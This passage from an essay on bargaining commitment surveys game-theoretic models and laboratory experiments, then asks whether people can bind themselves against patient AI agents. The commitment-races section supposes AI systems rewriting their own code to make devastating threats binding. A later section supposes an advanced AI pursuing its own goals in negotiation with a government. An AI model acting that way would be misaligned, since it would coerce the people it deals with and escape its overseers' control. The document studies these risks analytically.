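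Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2008. In their model, each side can pay a small cost to attempt a commitment, which succeeds or fails by chance. If attempts never failed, one side might take everything while the other made no attempt, or both might try and probably clash. If attempts sometimes fail, however, the only outcome is that both sides try to commit to the whole surplus, and they lose it whenever both succeed.

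A simplified version of the running example shows why this can be rational. Each attempt to commit succeeds half the time. If only one side succeeds, it takes the whole surplus, and if both succeed, the surplus is lost. If neither side is bound, they bargain freely and get 10/11 and 1/11. The table shows each side's expected payoff.

| Who tries to commit | Impatient side | Patient side | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
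| Neither | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Only the patient side | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Only the impatient side | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Both | 27% | 48% | 25% |

If attempts to commit are free, each side does better by trying, whatever the other does. When both try, the impatient side's expected share triples from 9% to 27%. The patient side's expected share falls by 43 percentage points, of which 18 go to the impatient side and 25 go to neither.

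The impatient side gains so much from trying to commit because its initial share is small. An attempt changes a side's share only if it succeeds and the rival's fails, in which case that side gets the whole surplus. This is a gain of 10/11 for the impatient side and 1/11 for the patient side, so the attempt is worth ten times as much to the impatient side. The risk of a clash deters neither side, because a side whose rival has committed to taking everything gets nothing whether or not it also commits.

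The difference matters when attempts to commit are costly. Trying to commit when the rival is also trying gains the patient side only 0.023 of the surplus, but gains the impatient side 0.227. If an attempt costs between these two amounts, only the impatient side tries. It expects 55% of the surplus before paying the cost, and no surplus is lost to impasse. Since the patient side drops out at a much lower cost, the impatient side would keep trying alone until the cost reached 0.455.

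The impatient side could also avoid a clash by asking for less, provided that the patient side saw the demand before deciding whether to attempt a commitment of its own. Suppose the impatient side tries to commit to 10/11 instead of everything. The patient side would gain 1/11 from its own attempt if the impatient side had failed and lose 1/11 if the impatient side had succeeded. These outcomes are equally likely, so even a tiny cost would deter the patient side from trying, and each side would expect half. The impatient side would not hold back like this if both sides had to choose at the same time, because if it expected no opposition, it would ask for everything.

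More reliable commitments make matters worse when both sides can use them.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Impatient side | Patient side | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 27% | 48% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% | 81% |

When both sides try to commit and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the impatient side gets only the 1/11 it could have had without any commitment, and the patient side gets slightly more. Each side still does better by trying to commit than by letting only its rival try.

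These figures depend on the assumption that an attempt succeeds equally often however much a side demands. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Dutta objects that this assumption makes the model predict disagreement "all too readily". A very high cost of retreat, for example, could force a bargainer to stick to a demand, but it is harder to think of something that would force one to back down regardless of what the other side does. In Dutta's own model with intermediate costs, neither side ever demands everything in equilibrium.

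One answer, from Miettinen and Vanberg's *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), is that bargainers usually justify their positions publicly, and later events can undermine the justification. A government might argue that each country should cut its carbon emissions in proportion to its emissions per head, then learn that its own are much higher than it thought. It now has an excuse to settle for less, which Miettinen and Vanberg, following Schelling, call a loophole. Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption seems reasonable when outside events like this cause commitments to fail. Dutta's fits better when a bargainer compares the penalty for backing down with what the rival's demand leaves for it.

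### Waiting for the other side's commitment to lapse

In 2014, Ellingsen and Miettinen extended their model to commitments that lapse at random times. Both sides commit to incompatible demands and wait. They agree when one side's commitment lapses.

A side whose commitment has lapsed could bind itself again and go back to waiting. Its rival therefore has to leave it only what waiting is worth. In a simplified version, write V₁ and V₂ for the value of waiting to the patient and the impatient side, r₁ and r₂ for their discount rates, and q for the lapse rate of both commitments. The patient side loses r₁V₁ a week through delay. With chance q its rival's commitment lapses, and it then gets 1 − V₂ instead of V₁. The expected gain must equal the loss, and the same is true for the impatient side:

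r₁V₁ = q(1 − V₁ − V₂)

r₂V₂ = q(1 − V₁ − V₂)

The right-hand sides are identical, so r₁V₁ = r₂V₂. The patient side can expect ten times as much as the impatient side, just as in Rubinstein's game. With commitments that last 20 weeks on average, the patient side's share is worth 77% of the surplus today and the impatient side's is worth 8%. Delay destroys the other 15%. The impatient side would have secured 24% with the same commitment if its rival had been unable to commit.

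The impatient side does better if its commitments last longer than its rival's. If its commitments last 200 weeks and the patient side's last 20, each side can expect 25% of the surplus. This makes up for the impatient side being ten times less patient, but the two sides lose half of the surplus by waiting.

Two-sided commitment alone doesn't cause clashes. Miettinen and Perea studied commitments that last one round and found that they led to immediate agreement, though they note that the waste would return if the commitments carried over into later rounds.

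### Public pledges by two governments

Governments often commit themselves by making promises to their own voters, and both sides in a dispute may do so. In 2005 Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed that this can create a prisoner's dilemma. If both leaders would be punished for breaking a pledge, both make large public demands that no agreement can satisfy. Both would be better off if neither made public demands, but a leader who held back alone would give the other an advantage.

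In a 2009 article on international crises, Tarar and Leventoğlu found that public pledges by both sides can lead to war, even when each government knows everything about the other. Suppose a war would leave each side with 0.35 of the value of a disputed territory, after its costs. Without any pledges, both would prefer an even split. Now suppose each leader has promised to win at least 0.6 and loses domestic support worth twice any shortfall. Half of the territory is then worth only 0.3 to each leader, less than the 0.35 from war. An uneven split doesn't help, because each leader needs almost 52% to prefer a deal to war, and they can't both get that much.

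Leaders may also claim that a territory is indivisible. Tarar and Leventoğlu suggest that this is sometimes just a tactic for extracting concessions, in which case a compromise may still be possible.

Both articles give governments a reason to negotiate in secret. Schelling had suggested in 1956 that two sides that fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks private, but each still has a reason to leak its own demand first.

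### Why unanimity makes clashes worse

The European Union, NATO and the World Trade Organization make some or all of their decisions unanimously, so any member can hold out for a concession. When Finland and Sweden were preparing to join NATO in 2022, for instance, President Erdoğan of Turkey publicly objected, and observers saw this as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other members.

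Miettinen and Vanberg extend the model of uncertain commitment to three or more equally patient parties. In each round, every party can try to commit to rejecting anything below a chosen share. A randomly chosen party then makes a proposal without being bound by its own commitment.

Suppose three parties must all agree, each attempt to commit to a demand succeeds half the time, and a round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%. In one equilibrium, each party tries to commit to about 42%. If only one of the two responders is committed, it gets 42% and the others get 29% each. If both are committed, the proposer would rather wait than meet their demands, so a quarter of all rounds end without a deal. More patient parties would demand less. If a round of delay reduced the deal's value by only 1%, each would ask for 34%.

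The parties could avoid delay by asking for less. If each committed to 35%, a proposer could satisfy two bound responders and still keep 30%. But a responder might ask for 40%, hoping that the other responder's commitment will fail and free an extra 5%. The higher demand benefits the responder if attempts to commit fail more often than they succeed. With three parties, immediate agreement is therefore possible only if attempts succeed at least half the time, and even then the parties may end up in the wasteful equilibrium.

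The required success rate rises with the number of parties, from 92% for ten to 97% for 27, the number of states in the European Union. In the worst equilibrium, all but one of the responders' commitments have to fail before anyone can make a deal. With ten parties and attempts that succeed half the time, the chance of agreement in each round is 2%, so a deal would take about 51 rounds on average.

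Majority voting removes the problem in this model. A proposer who needs only some votes leaves out whoever has asked for too much. Responders who want to be included then undercut one another until nobody commits to more than they could expect by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg find that even a rule requiring all but one person to agree is enough. Two bargainers can't use this remedy, because neither can make an agreement without the other.

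### Commitment races

In Schelling's letters, the danger comes from slow communication. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how it can also arise between agents that can predict one another's decisions, as advanced AI systems might by studying each other's code. Each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have done, so it may commit before it has thought properly about what to demand.

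Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they make binding demands of anyone they expect to give in, and they themselves give in to demands that are already binding, since refusing would only make things worse.

In the race to commit first, the order of moves can depend on what each agent knows when it chooses, rather than on clock time. An agent that works out its rival's commitment before making its own choice has moved second, even if the two never meet. Patience does not help, because neither side is waiting for a better offer. Thinking for longer can even hurt an agent, since it may discover a rival's commitment and then yield to it.

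If both agents commit without knowing what the other has done, they may lock themselves into conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above its rival's share under the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most each could get.

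The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can easily conflict. Suppose one system could use the whole surplus and the other could use no more than half of it. The Nash solution gives each of them half, because that split maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system two-thirds and the second one-third. If each system follows the rule that favours it, their claims add up to 7/6 of the surplus, and each regards the other as the aggressor.

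Kokotajlo argues that intelligence might not prevent this, because the pressure to commit early acts on systems before they are wise enough to foresee the problem and choose more sensible commitments. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing before the others. To the objection that people seldom carry out devastating threats, he answers that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine that she could have made the threat binding. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

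One response is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose the impatient side commits to demanding 70% of the surplus and the patient side considers half fair. If the patient side accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7, the impatient side gets a little less than half on average, so it would have done better to ask for half. But this policy leaves the patient side with only about 21% on average, instead of the 30% it would get by always accepting.

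Such a policy also limits the damage when two sides disagree about fairness. In the example above, the system that considers half fair would still accept its rival's demand for two-thirds nearly three-quarters of the time. But the policy deters only rivals who foresee it. If a rival has already committed without thinking, each refusal wastes the surplus. An agent that considered only the consequences from that point on would accept, which is why Kokotajlo's agents are so easy to exploit.

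*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent doesn't need to hurry as long as it decides on its own commitment before examining its rivals. Both sides could therefore think for as long as they like and then bind themselves to moderate demands.

The post also proposes penalties that grow with the size of the conflict. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty prompts a further one from the other side, but the process stops when both sides have 47%. A small misjudgement therefore destroys 6% of the pie instead of all of it. Larger misjudgements still destroy much more. Under the same rule, two sides that each claimed 60% would end up with 20% each.

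Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might decide to give in to rivals who committed before they could have known it would give in. This exception doesn't reward anyone who commits in order to exploit it, but if many agents make it, those who commit blindly do best, and the race to commit starts again. The author still thought that graduated penalties could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

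A reader of the post suggested that refusing a bound agent's demand can punish the decision to create the agent, even though it can't change the agent itself. If unfair bargainers often disguise themselves as agents that never had a choice, others will learn to suspect and refuse all such agents. Blind commitment would then stop being advantageous, but only if those who might create such agents expect the refusals before they act.

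## What laboratory experiments show

Most of the models assume that bargainers take as much as their position allows. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, where they set how much delay costs each side and who can make a binding demand. An impatient bargainer has less to gain from commitment if a more patient rival doesn't fully exploit the advantage that patience gives. Commitment may also achieve less than the models suggest if people hesitate to make large binding demands, or if their opponents reject those demands out of anger.

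### Does patience pay?

Kim and colleagues had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain in pairs over $50 in Rubinstein's game of alternating offers. The students finished bargaining in a single session, but each refusal delayed the eventual payment. In the main version, the delay was a week for one student in each pair and a month for the other, and both knew this. Each refusal also had a 25% chance of ending the talks with nothing for either student. Students played ten games against changing opponents and received the money from one game.

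In their opening offers, students facing weekly delays asked for 54.1% of the money on average, and those facing monthly delays asked for 52.1%. The difference was statistically significant and grew from 0.8 percentage points in the first five games to 3.2 in the last five. But about half of all opening offers were equal splits.

The advantage may have been so small partly because both sides faced the same risk of breakdown. Suppose students consider money worth 1% less if it arrives a week late and about 4% less if it arrives a month late. With a 25% chance of breakdown, Rubinstein's theory then predicts that the more patient student gets about 60% when making the first offer, and the less patient student about 55%. This predicted gap of about five points would be larger if the students were less patient than assumed here.

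In a second version, every payment arrived a week later than in the first, so even an immediate agreement brought no money that day. Both kinds of student now asked for 53.2% on average. Patience remained an advantage only among students who asked for more than half.

In a third version, each refusal delayed payment to both students by a week, but one of them also had to wait an extra week for any payment. Students with the extra wait asked for 53.3%, and their opponents asked for 51.9%. A constant discount rate wouldn't produce this difference, because the extra wait would reduce the value of every agreement by the same proportion. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to present bias, a tendency to care much more about a delay that starts today than about an equal delay later. Students who can't be paid today aren't tempted to accept a smaller share for immediate payment.

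Students with the extra wait might instead have wanted compensation for it. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the students' opponents rarely offered them more than half. In the last five games, only about 4% of the opponents' opening offers were above half.

If present bias is the explanation, an impatient person might gain by publicly arranging to be paid late. This commitment would be unusual because it would make the bargainer more patient without fixing a demand. Kim and colleagues credit the idea to an anonymous reviewer and suggest testing it in a later experiment.

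In an earlier study, *Time Preferences*, Manzini (2001) measured how much her subjects minded waiting for money and then had them bargain. An immediate agreement paid out the next day, and a later one paid out after a month. Proposers knew their opponents' measured discount factors but made opening offers that were almost unrelated to them. Subjects did respond to delay when it reduced the payment instead of postponing it.

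Kim and colleagues report results compatible with this. They also measured some of their students' discount rates and found only weak links with bargaining behaviour. Such measurements are imprecise, and a student may not know how to use the fact that an opponent's discount factor is 0.93. It is much easier to see the advantage of facing someone who has to wait a month after each refusal. Patience may therefore help a bargainer mainly when both sides can easily see who is more patient.

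In *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, Heggedal and McKay (2024) compared several ways of making delay costly in games of two or three rounds. The 300 participants, students in Oslo and Copenhagen, played 1,500 games. When each refusal reduced the money available, the opening offer should have been 16%, 40% or 60% of the total, depending on the number of rounds and how quickly each side's money shrank. The average offers were all between 42% and 45%.

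When refusals delayed payment instead, opening offers averaged between 45% and 50%. In two of four statistical tests, proposers offered less to responders who would have to wait a month than to those who would have to wait a week. In a separate online experiment with a real week between rounds, offers averaged 43% to 45%, and responders refused about a third of them.

The impatient side in the running example, which gets 1/11 in Rubinstein's game, might therefore get considerably more from a human rival even without commitment. The experiments don't show how much more. The monthly delays in Kim and colleagues' experiment were only about four times as long as the weekly ones.

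### Committing when delay is costly

Kim and colleagues' students could not commit themselves. Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt (2014), in *That's my final offer! Bargaining behavior with costly delay and credible commitment*, let some proposers commit to an offer. Delay cost both sides the same in some of their experiments and cost one side more in others.

Commitment raised the payoffs of proposers who used it, contrary to standard theory. It was particularly effective when one proposer had to deal with several responders who had reason to hold out. A developer who needs every plot on a street has this problem, because each owner may hope to sell last and charge the most. However, there was evidence that commitment led to more failed agreements and reduced total gains.

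Swope and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two kinds of responder. Sincere responders accept any offer that meets their minimum. Strategic responders try to earn as much as they can, so they refuse an acceptable offer if they expect a better one later.

Suppose a proposer offers 20% and will raise this to 40% if the responder refuses. A strategic responder refuses the first offer unless waiting would at least halve the value of the second. If the proposer is bound to 20%, the strategic responder gains nothing by waiting and accepts immediately. But a sincere responder with a minimum of 40% never accepts. The commitment can therefore get the proposer a larger share from some responders but prevent agreement with others.

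The behaviour of strategic responders is consistent with Schelling's argument. But a higher payoff for committed proposers doesn't show that commitment overcame a patience disadvantage unless those proposers also lost more from delay than the responders did.

An earlier experiment on the same holdout problem suggests that commitment might lead to more failures because a proposer bound to the first offer can't use later rounds to correct a mistake. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) found that people bargained more aggressively at first when they had several rounds than when they had only one. Yet nearly all the exchanges eventually took place, and the extra rounds raised the total gains.

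### Asking for half with the power to ask for more

Students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment had considerable power to commit but made little use of it. At a laboratory in Jena, 288 students each played one of three versions of a game about dividing 12 euros. They played 16 rounds, each with a different opponent. A proposer made one offer to a responder, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing.

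In one version, only the responder could commit, by setting a binding minimum that the proposer saw before making an offer. A responder who cared only about money should have set the minimum at 10 euros, which would have left the proposer with 2 euros, the same as in an impasse. In the two versions where responders could commit, they asked for 6.4 euros on average, and none asked for 10.

Responders still earned more when only they could commit, about 5.9 euros in the final round compared with about 3.6 in the ordinary version without commitments. Proposers earned about 5.7 euros instead of 5.9, a difference that was not statistically significant, so almost all of the responders' gain came from reaching agreement more often. In the ordinary version, proposers made increasingly greedy offers without knowing what the responder would refuse. When they could see a binding minimum, they could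 meet it, and by the end agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely.

In the third version, both sides could commit at the same time. Most proposers and most responders committed to about half, even though it was safer for a proposer to wait, see the responder's minimum and then match it. By the final rounds nearly everyone asked for 5 or 6 euros, and almost no money was lost.

This is very different from Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, in which both sides try to commit to the whole surplus. The equal split gave the students two obviously compatible demands. But they also had 16 rounds to learn this, and they reached agreement less often at the start. Two governments making public pledges before a summit may have only one chance.

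People may also avoid making their commitments fully binding. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose both a minimum and a penalty for accepting less. A higher penalty cost responders nothing unless they backed down.

As with Schelling's house bet, a commitment was fully credible only if the penalty was larger than anything the responder could gain by backing down. Proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when the penalty was that large, but fewer than 40% of responders chose one that large.

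Women and people who disliked inequality were more likely to choose a penalty that was too low. They may have wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer also had a high minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by telling some responders the proposer's minimum, and the results suggested it was probably wrong. Chlaß and Miettinen report that responders' commitments in the experiment did not depend on this information.

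### A binding offer and a good reason

Anonymous students dividing an experimenter's money have little reason to think that either deserves more than half. In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) gave one side such a reason. They asked 172 students at Pennsylvania State University to act as the heads of two departments sharing a salary budget. The student who did better in a quiz was the "high performer". The imaginary company had given high performers 75% of the budget in previous years, so the high performer could appeal to precedent and the other student to equality.

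Each pair bargained under one of three procedures:

| Procedure | Pairs | High performer's average share in agreements | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of free bargaining | 29 | 55% | 1 |
| The same, with the option of an irrevocable final offer | 29 | 60% | 0 |
| A single final offer and no discussion | 28 | 64% | 2 |

Only three high performers used the option of a final offer, and they got 69% on average. High performers who had the option but didn't use it got 58%, compared with 55% for those without the option. Merely being able to commit seems to have helped, although this difference is small.

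Giving high performers the option to make a final offer mainly made low performers concede more. After a high performer's opening offer, low performers proposed giving the high performer an average of 54% when that option was available, compared with 45% in ordinary bargaining. The option didn't noticeably change high performers' opening offers, and it had little effect on either side's view of what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair.

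Precedent also seems to have made unequal offers easier to accept. Bolton and Karagözoğlu compare their results with an earlier ultimatum game by List and Cherry, in which proposers had also earned their position but had no 75–25 precedent to cite. Responders in that game rejected 31% to 44% of demands for more than half. When high performers made a single final offer in Bolton and Karagözoğlu's experiment, only two of the 28 offers failed.

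This supports Schelling's view that a committed bargainer needs a rationale for the demand. But the precedent seems to have limited what high performers could get, since settlements rarely exceeded 75%. An impatient bargainer may therefore do better to commit to a figure the other side already recognises than to the largest figure it might accept.

### Committing to cooperate too early

Kai Konrad and Marcel Thum argued that a one-sided commitment can also make agreement less likely. In their model, two parties decide whether to contribute to a public good, such as cleaner air, and each knows only its own cost of contributing. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann tested the model on 360 people in Magdeburg in *To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014).

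If both players contributed, each gained 10 points minus a private cost between 1 and 9. If only one contributed, that player lost their private cost and the other gained 10 points. One player proposed a payment, in either direction, in return for both contributing, and the other accepted or refused. In half the sessions, the proposer was already committed to contributing whatever happened.

Suppose the responder's private cost is 4. If nobody has committed and refusal means neither contributes, the responder gets nothing by refusing and 6 by agreeing, so the proposer can ask for a payment of nearly 6. If the proposer has already committed, the responder gets 10 by refusing and 6 by agreeing, so the proposer has to pay at least 4.

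Under these rules, the players agreed 72% of the time without a commitment and 36% of the time with one. In theory, committed proposers should have offered a payment of 5 points, but they offered only 0.8 on average. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the proposers were reluctant to pay still more to someone who was already better off.

When players without a commitment could still choose to contribute after a refusal, the gap narrowed to 55% against 47% and was no longer statistically significant. Some responders seem to have refused good offers hoping the proposer would contribute anyway. When players could also chat for three minutes beforehand, agreement rose to 91% without a commitment and 73% with one. The chat made committed proposers more generous, and some responders accepted deals that left them worse off, apparently out of sympathy for the proposer's position.

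The proposers in this experiment had committed themselves to giving something away, so the rival already had the benefit of their contribution. A binding demand for half of the surplus would leave the rival with nothing until it agreed, so the experiment doesn't show that such demands are a bad idea. It is more relevant to a government that promises to cut its emissions before negotiating with others and hopes they will follow its example.

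### Why people ask for less than they could get

A sense of fairness probably accounts for many of the equal splits, but it doesn't fully explain Chlaß and Miettinen's results. A proposer in their ordinary game and a responder with a binding minimum had nearly the same power, since each could make a demand that the other player had to accept or refuse. Yet proposers asked for much more than those responders did. If both groups had cared only about a fair result, they should have made similar demands.

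Mistakes could explain some of the caution. People are more likely to make a poor choice when it costs them little. Refusing a binding demand for 9 of the 12 euros costs a proposer only 1 euro, since accepting leaves 3 and an impasse leaves 2. Refusing a demand for 6 costs 4 euros. A responder who expects occasional mistakes therefore has good reason to ask for less than 10. Mistakes don't explain why proposers committed themselves to half when they could have waited safely.

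Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity fits the results better. A large binding demand rules out every outcome in which the other side does well, so the other side may retaliate by refusing. A demand for half still allows an equal split, so it gives less cause for resentment. When both sides ask for half, neither has reason to retaliate.

Another possible explanation is a preference for equal opportunity, meaning that people care about how many real choices each side has. Someone with fewer choices might expect compensation, and someone with more might be willing to give it. Students who reasoned in terms of equal rights in a questionnaire about moral dilemmas tended to bargain as this idea predicts. The idea, which Chlaß had helped to develop in earlier work, predicts much the same behaviour as reciprocity in this game, so the experiment can't clearly separate the two.

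If people object mainly to unequal shares, they will resist an impatient bargainer's demand for 70% just as much however the bargainer makes it. If they also object to someone deliberately taking away their choices, the bargainer might do better with a limit that already existed for another reason than with one created for the negotiation.

### Small stakes and student bargainers

Punishing a greedy opponent costs little in most of these experiments. In the Jena game, refusing a demand for 9 euros cost the proposer 1 euro, less than many people would pay to protest an unfair split. A company that would lose millions by refusing an equally lopsided offer might accept it, so the experiments may underestimate how much a committed bargainer can get when the stakes are high. However, unlike the students in Jena, who met each opponent only once, a company may expect to meet the same rival again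 and refuse in order to discourage similar demands.

Nearly all the participants whose background is known were university students, and many of those at Pennsylvania State were studying economics or business. Professional negotiators might exploit commitment more fully, because they have more practice and their employers expect good terms. They might also recognise the tactic sooner and respond with one of their own. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

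Patience is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Waiting a month for $25 is an inconvenience, but a business running out of cash may not survive the month. Its rival would have much more to gain by holding out than the students in Irvine did, and might be less inclined to offer an equal split.

The experiments also made commitment unusually easy. In Jena, the software enforced each student's minimum and showed it to the other side, free of charge. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, had to find someone to take his bet and then convince a seller who would rather not believe him.

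## Whether people could bind themselves against patient AI agents

Outside the laboratory, AI agents have begun to buy and bargain for people. Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's Dots, which compete with Meta's assistant Muse, can send emails and make purchases for anyone who pays $20 a month and connects the relevant accounts.

Suppose an AI agent always minds delay less than the people it deals with. The agent is then the patient side, which discounts at 1% a week, and the people are the impatient side, which discounts at 10%. Whether they can make up for this by committing themselves depends on whom they face. A shopper haggling with a company's software is dealing with the company, which sets the software's limits and can change them. If a government bargained with an advanced AI system that pursued its own goals, the system might set its own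 limits. Such negotiations are still hypothetical, so most arguments about them rest on theory.

A commitment works only if it is binding, visible to the rival, made before any commitment by the rival, and too long for a patient rival to wait out.

### The shopper and the company's software

The company can usually bind itself more easily than the customer can. It can program its software never to sell a camera below $380, and a customer in a chat window has nobody else to appeal to, like a customer facing a cashier at a pizza chain. A concession could also be expensive, because if one customer found an argument that unlocked a discount, others could use it on every other copy of the software.

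The shopper can try the same tactic. Suppose the camera is worth $400 to her and the company would accept $300. She tells her agent to pay at most $350 and leaves it to haggle. She has to keep her true ceiling to herself, because an agent that knew she would pay $400 could go that high. However, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Know What?* that a buyer's agent may need to know the most its user would pay, because this helps it decide when to walk away.

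The shopper's $350 limit binds her agent only until she changes it. If she can send new instructions within a day, the company loses almost nothing by refusing, and she can secure only about $9.20 of the $100 surplus, up from about $9.10. If she pays from an account whose spending cap her bank takes four weeks to raise, she can secure about $13. To get half, she would need a cap that held for 60 weeks. Being able to buy from a rival shop protects most shoppers better than these limits do.

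People seem willing to leave the haggling to an agent. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market called Project Deal, in which its Claude agents traded on behalf of about 70 employees. Erdogan and colleagues report that the employees told their agents what prices they hoped for and how to negotiate, and then stepped aside. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

### Laws, votes and rule-bound software

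Institutions have stronger commitment devices. A law certain to stand for two years would let the impatient side secure about 68% of the surplus from a rival that discounts at 1% a week. But an AI system might be far more patient. If it discounted at 0.1% a week, the same law would get the impatient side only 11%.

A ratification vote depends less on time, but it is vulnerable to a rival that predicts people well. In the earlier example, the deciding legislator's minimum lay somewhere between 0 and 0.6 of the surplus. The patient side had to guess it, and each side could expect about 0.42. A rival that could work out the minimum from the legislator's speeches and voting record would offer exactly that amount. The impatient side's average share would then fall to 0.3, while the rival's would rise to 0.7, partly because the legislator would reject no offers.

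A rival that is good at prediction can also spot bluffs. A government may publish a limit that it would abandon under pressure, hoping to pass for a stubborn type, but it gains nothing if the rival can tell that it would give way. A government that really can't go beyond its limit benefits when the rival understands this, just as Schelling's house buyer does better when the seller knows about his bet.

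Current models seem better at understanding the other side's preferences than at exploiting them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave AI negotiators information about their counterparts' preferences. The models took it into account accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side didn't reliably get better terms. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the two sides' priorities did.

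An institution could also hand the decision to software that its officials can't overrule in time. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A much safer version would be a purchasing program that signs any contract at or below a published price and rejects the rest. It would bind the institution only if no official could sign a contract by another route, and the rival would need a way to check this, as with any delegate's contract.

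### Two programs that read each other's code

An AI agent might make its commitment visible by letting the other side read its code. Game theorists study an extreme case, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then outputs an action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one.

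Suppose each side can make a modest or a greedy demand. The table shows the share a side gets. Greedy demands cause delay, which wastes some of the surplus.

| Own demand | Rival is modest | Rival is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Greedy | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A greedy demand brings more whatever the rival does, so two sides that choose for themselves both make one and get 0.3 each. Suppose instead that each side submits a program that reads the other's program, makes the modest demand if the two are identical, and otherwise makes the greedy demand. Both programs then make the modest demand, and each side gets 0.5. A side that switched to any other program would face a greedy demand and get at most 0.3.

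This program is often called CliqueBot. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes it as extremely fragile, because two people who wrote slightly different versions, perhaps differing only by an extra space in the code, would end up making greedy demands of each other.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) proposed a program that checks what its rival does rather than how its rival's code is written. With a small probability, say 10%, it makes the modest demand without simulating its rival. Otherwise it simulates the rival and copies its demand. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but each level has a 10% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after ten levels on average. The last level always makes the modest demand, and every earlier level copies it.

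A program that is always greedy gets 0.7 from Oesterheld's program 10% of the time and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of 0.34, which is less than it would get by being modest. With three players this method fails, because each simulation usually starts two more. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a new version in which all the programs use the same sequence of random numbers.

Readable code doesn't determine who gets more. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Suppose two programs each name a share, and both sides get nothing if the shares add up to more than the surplus. Neither side can guarantee itself anything, so one side gets 10/11 of the surplus in some equilibria, and each gets half in others. Readable code lets both sides commit credibly, which gives neither an advantage unless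 one can commit first.

### From a short program to a trained network

Most AI agents run on neural networks, which contain billions of numbers set by training. Unlike a short program, a neural network has no line stating that the agent will refuse any offer below half.

A program could in principle require a mathematical proof of how its rival will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which looks for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. But Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output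 of a large neural network.

A proof that a network will never accept less than half would have to cover every conversation it might have, including arguments nobody has thought of yet. Oesterheld's method runs the network instead of relying on a proof, but each run tests only one conversation. The rival would also need the network's exact weights and any software around it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing a model's source code may be impractical. Revealing it could also be unwise, since a rival with a copy could search for an argument that makes the network give in.

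Even a complete inspection might not be enough. *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises the problem that the owner could change the code afterwards. The rival would need assurance that the version it inspected is the one negotiating.

Less complete knowledge may still help. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to read other agents' programs approximately. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about their opponents, for example when one agent can question another but can't see inside it. In their experiments with games like the one above, the programs could sustain more cooperation as they learned more about each other.

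It would be much easier to put the commitment outside the network. A few lines of ordinary code could pass on the network's messages but block any acceptance of less than half. The rival would then only have to check that the code is running and that the network can't make a deal another way. People could use the same device by putting the code around a software delegate of their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that people will have good reason to build systems that can make credible commitments, since these can help parties that don't trust each other to cooperate. It also warns that this ability creates new risks.

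### Who would commit first, and for how long

An AI agent with a device of this kind could bind itself in seconds. Argentina's Congress took a week to pass the Lock Law, and a fast rival that read the bill on the first day could have made its own binding demand before the vote. Institutions can avoid such a race by committing themselves before they expect a negotiation, for example through a constitution or a standing rule. An AI agent's speed doesn't help it against a limit that already exists, unless it has already bound itself to ignore such limits.

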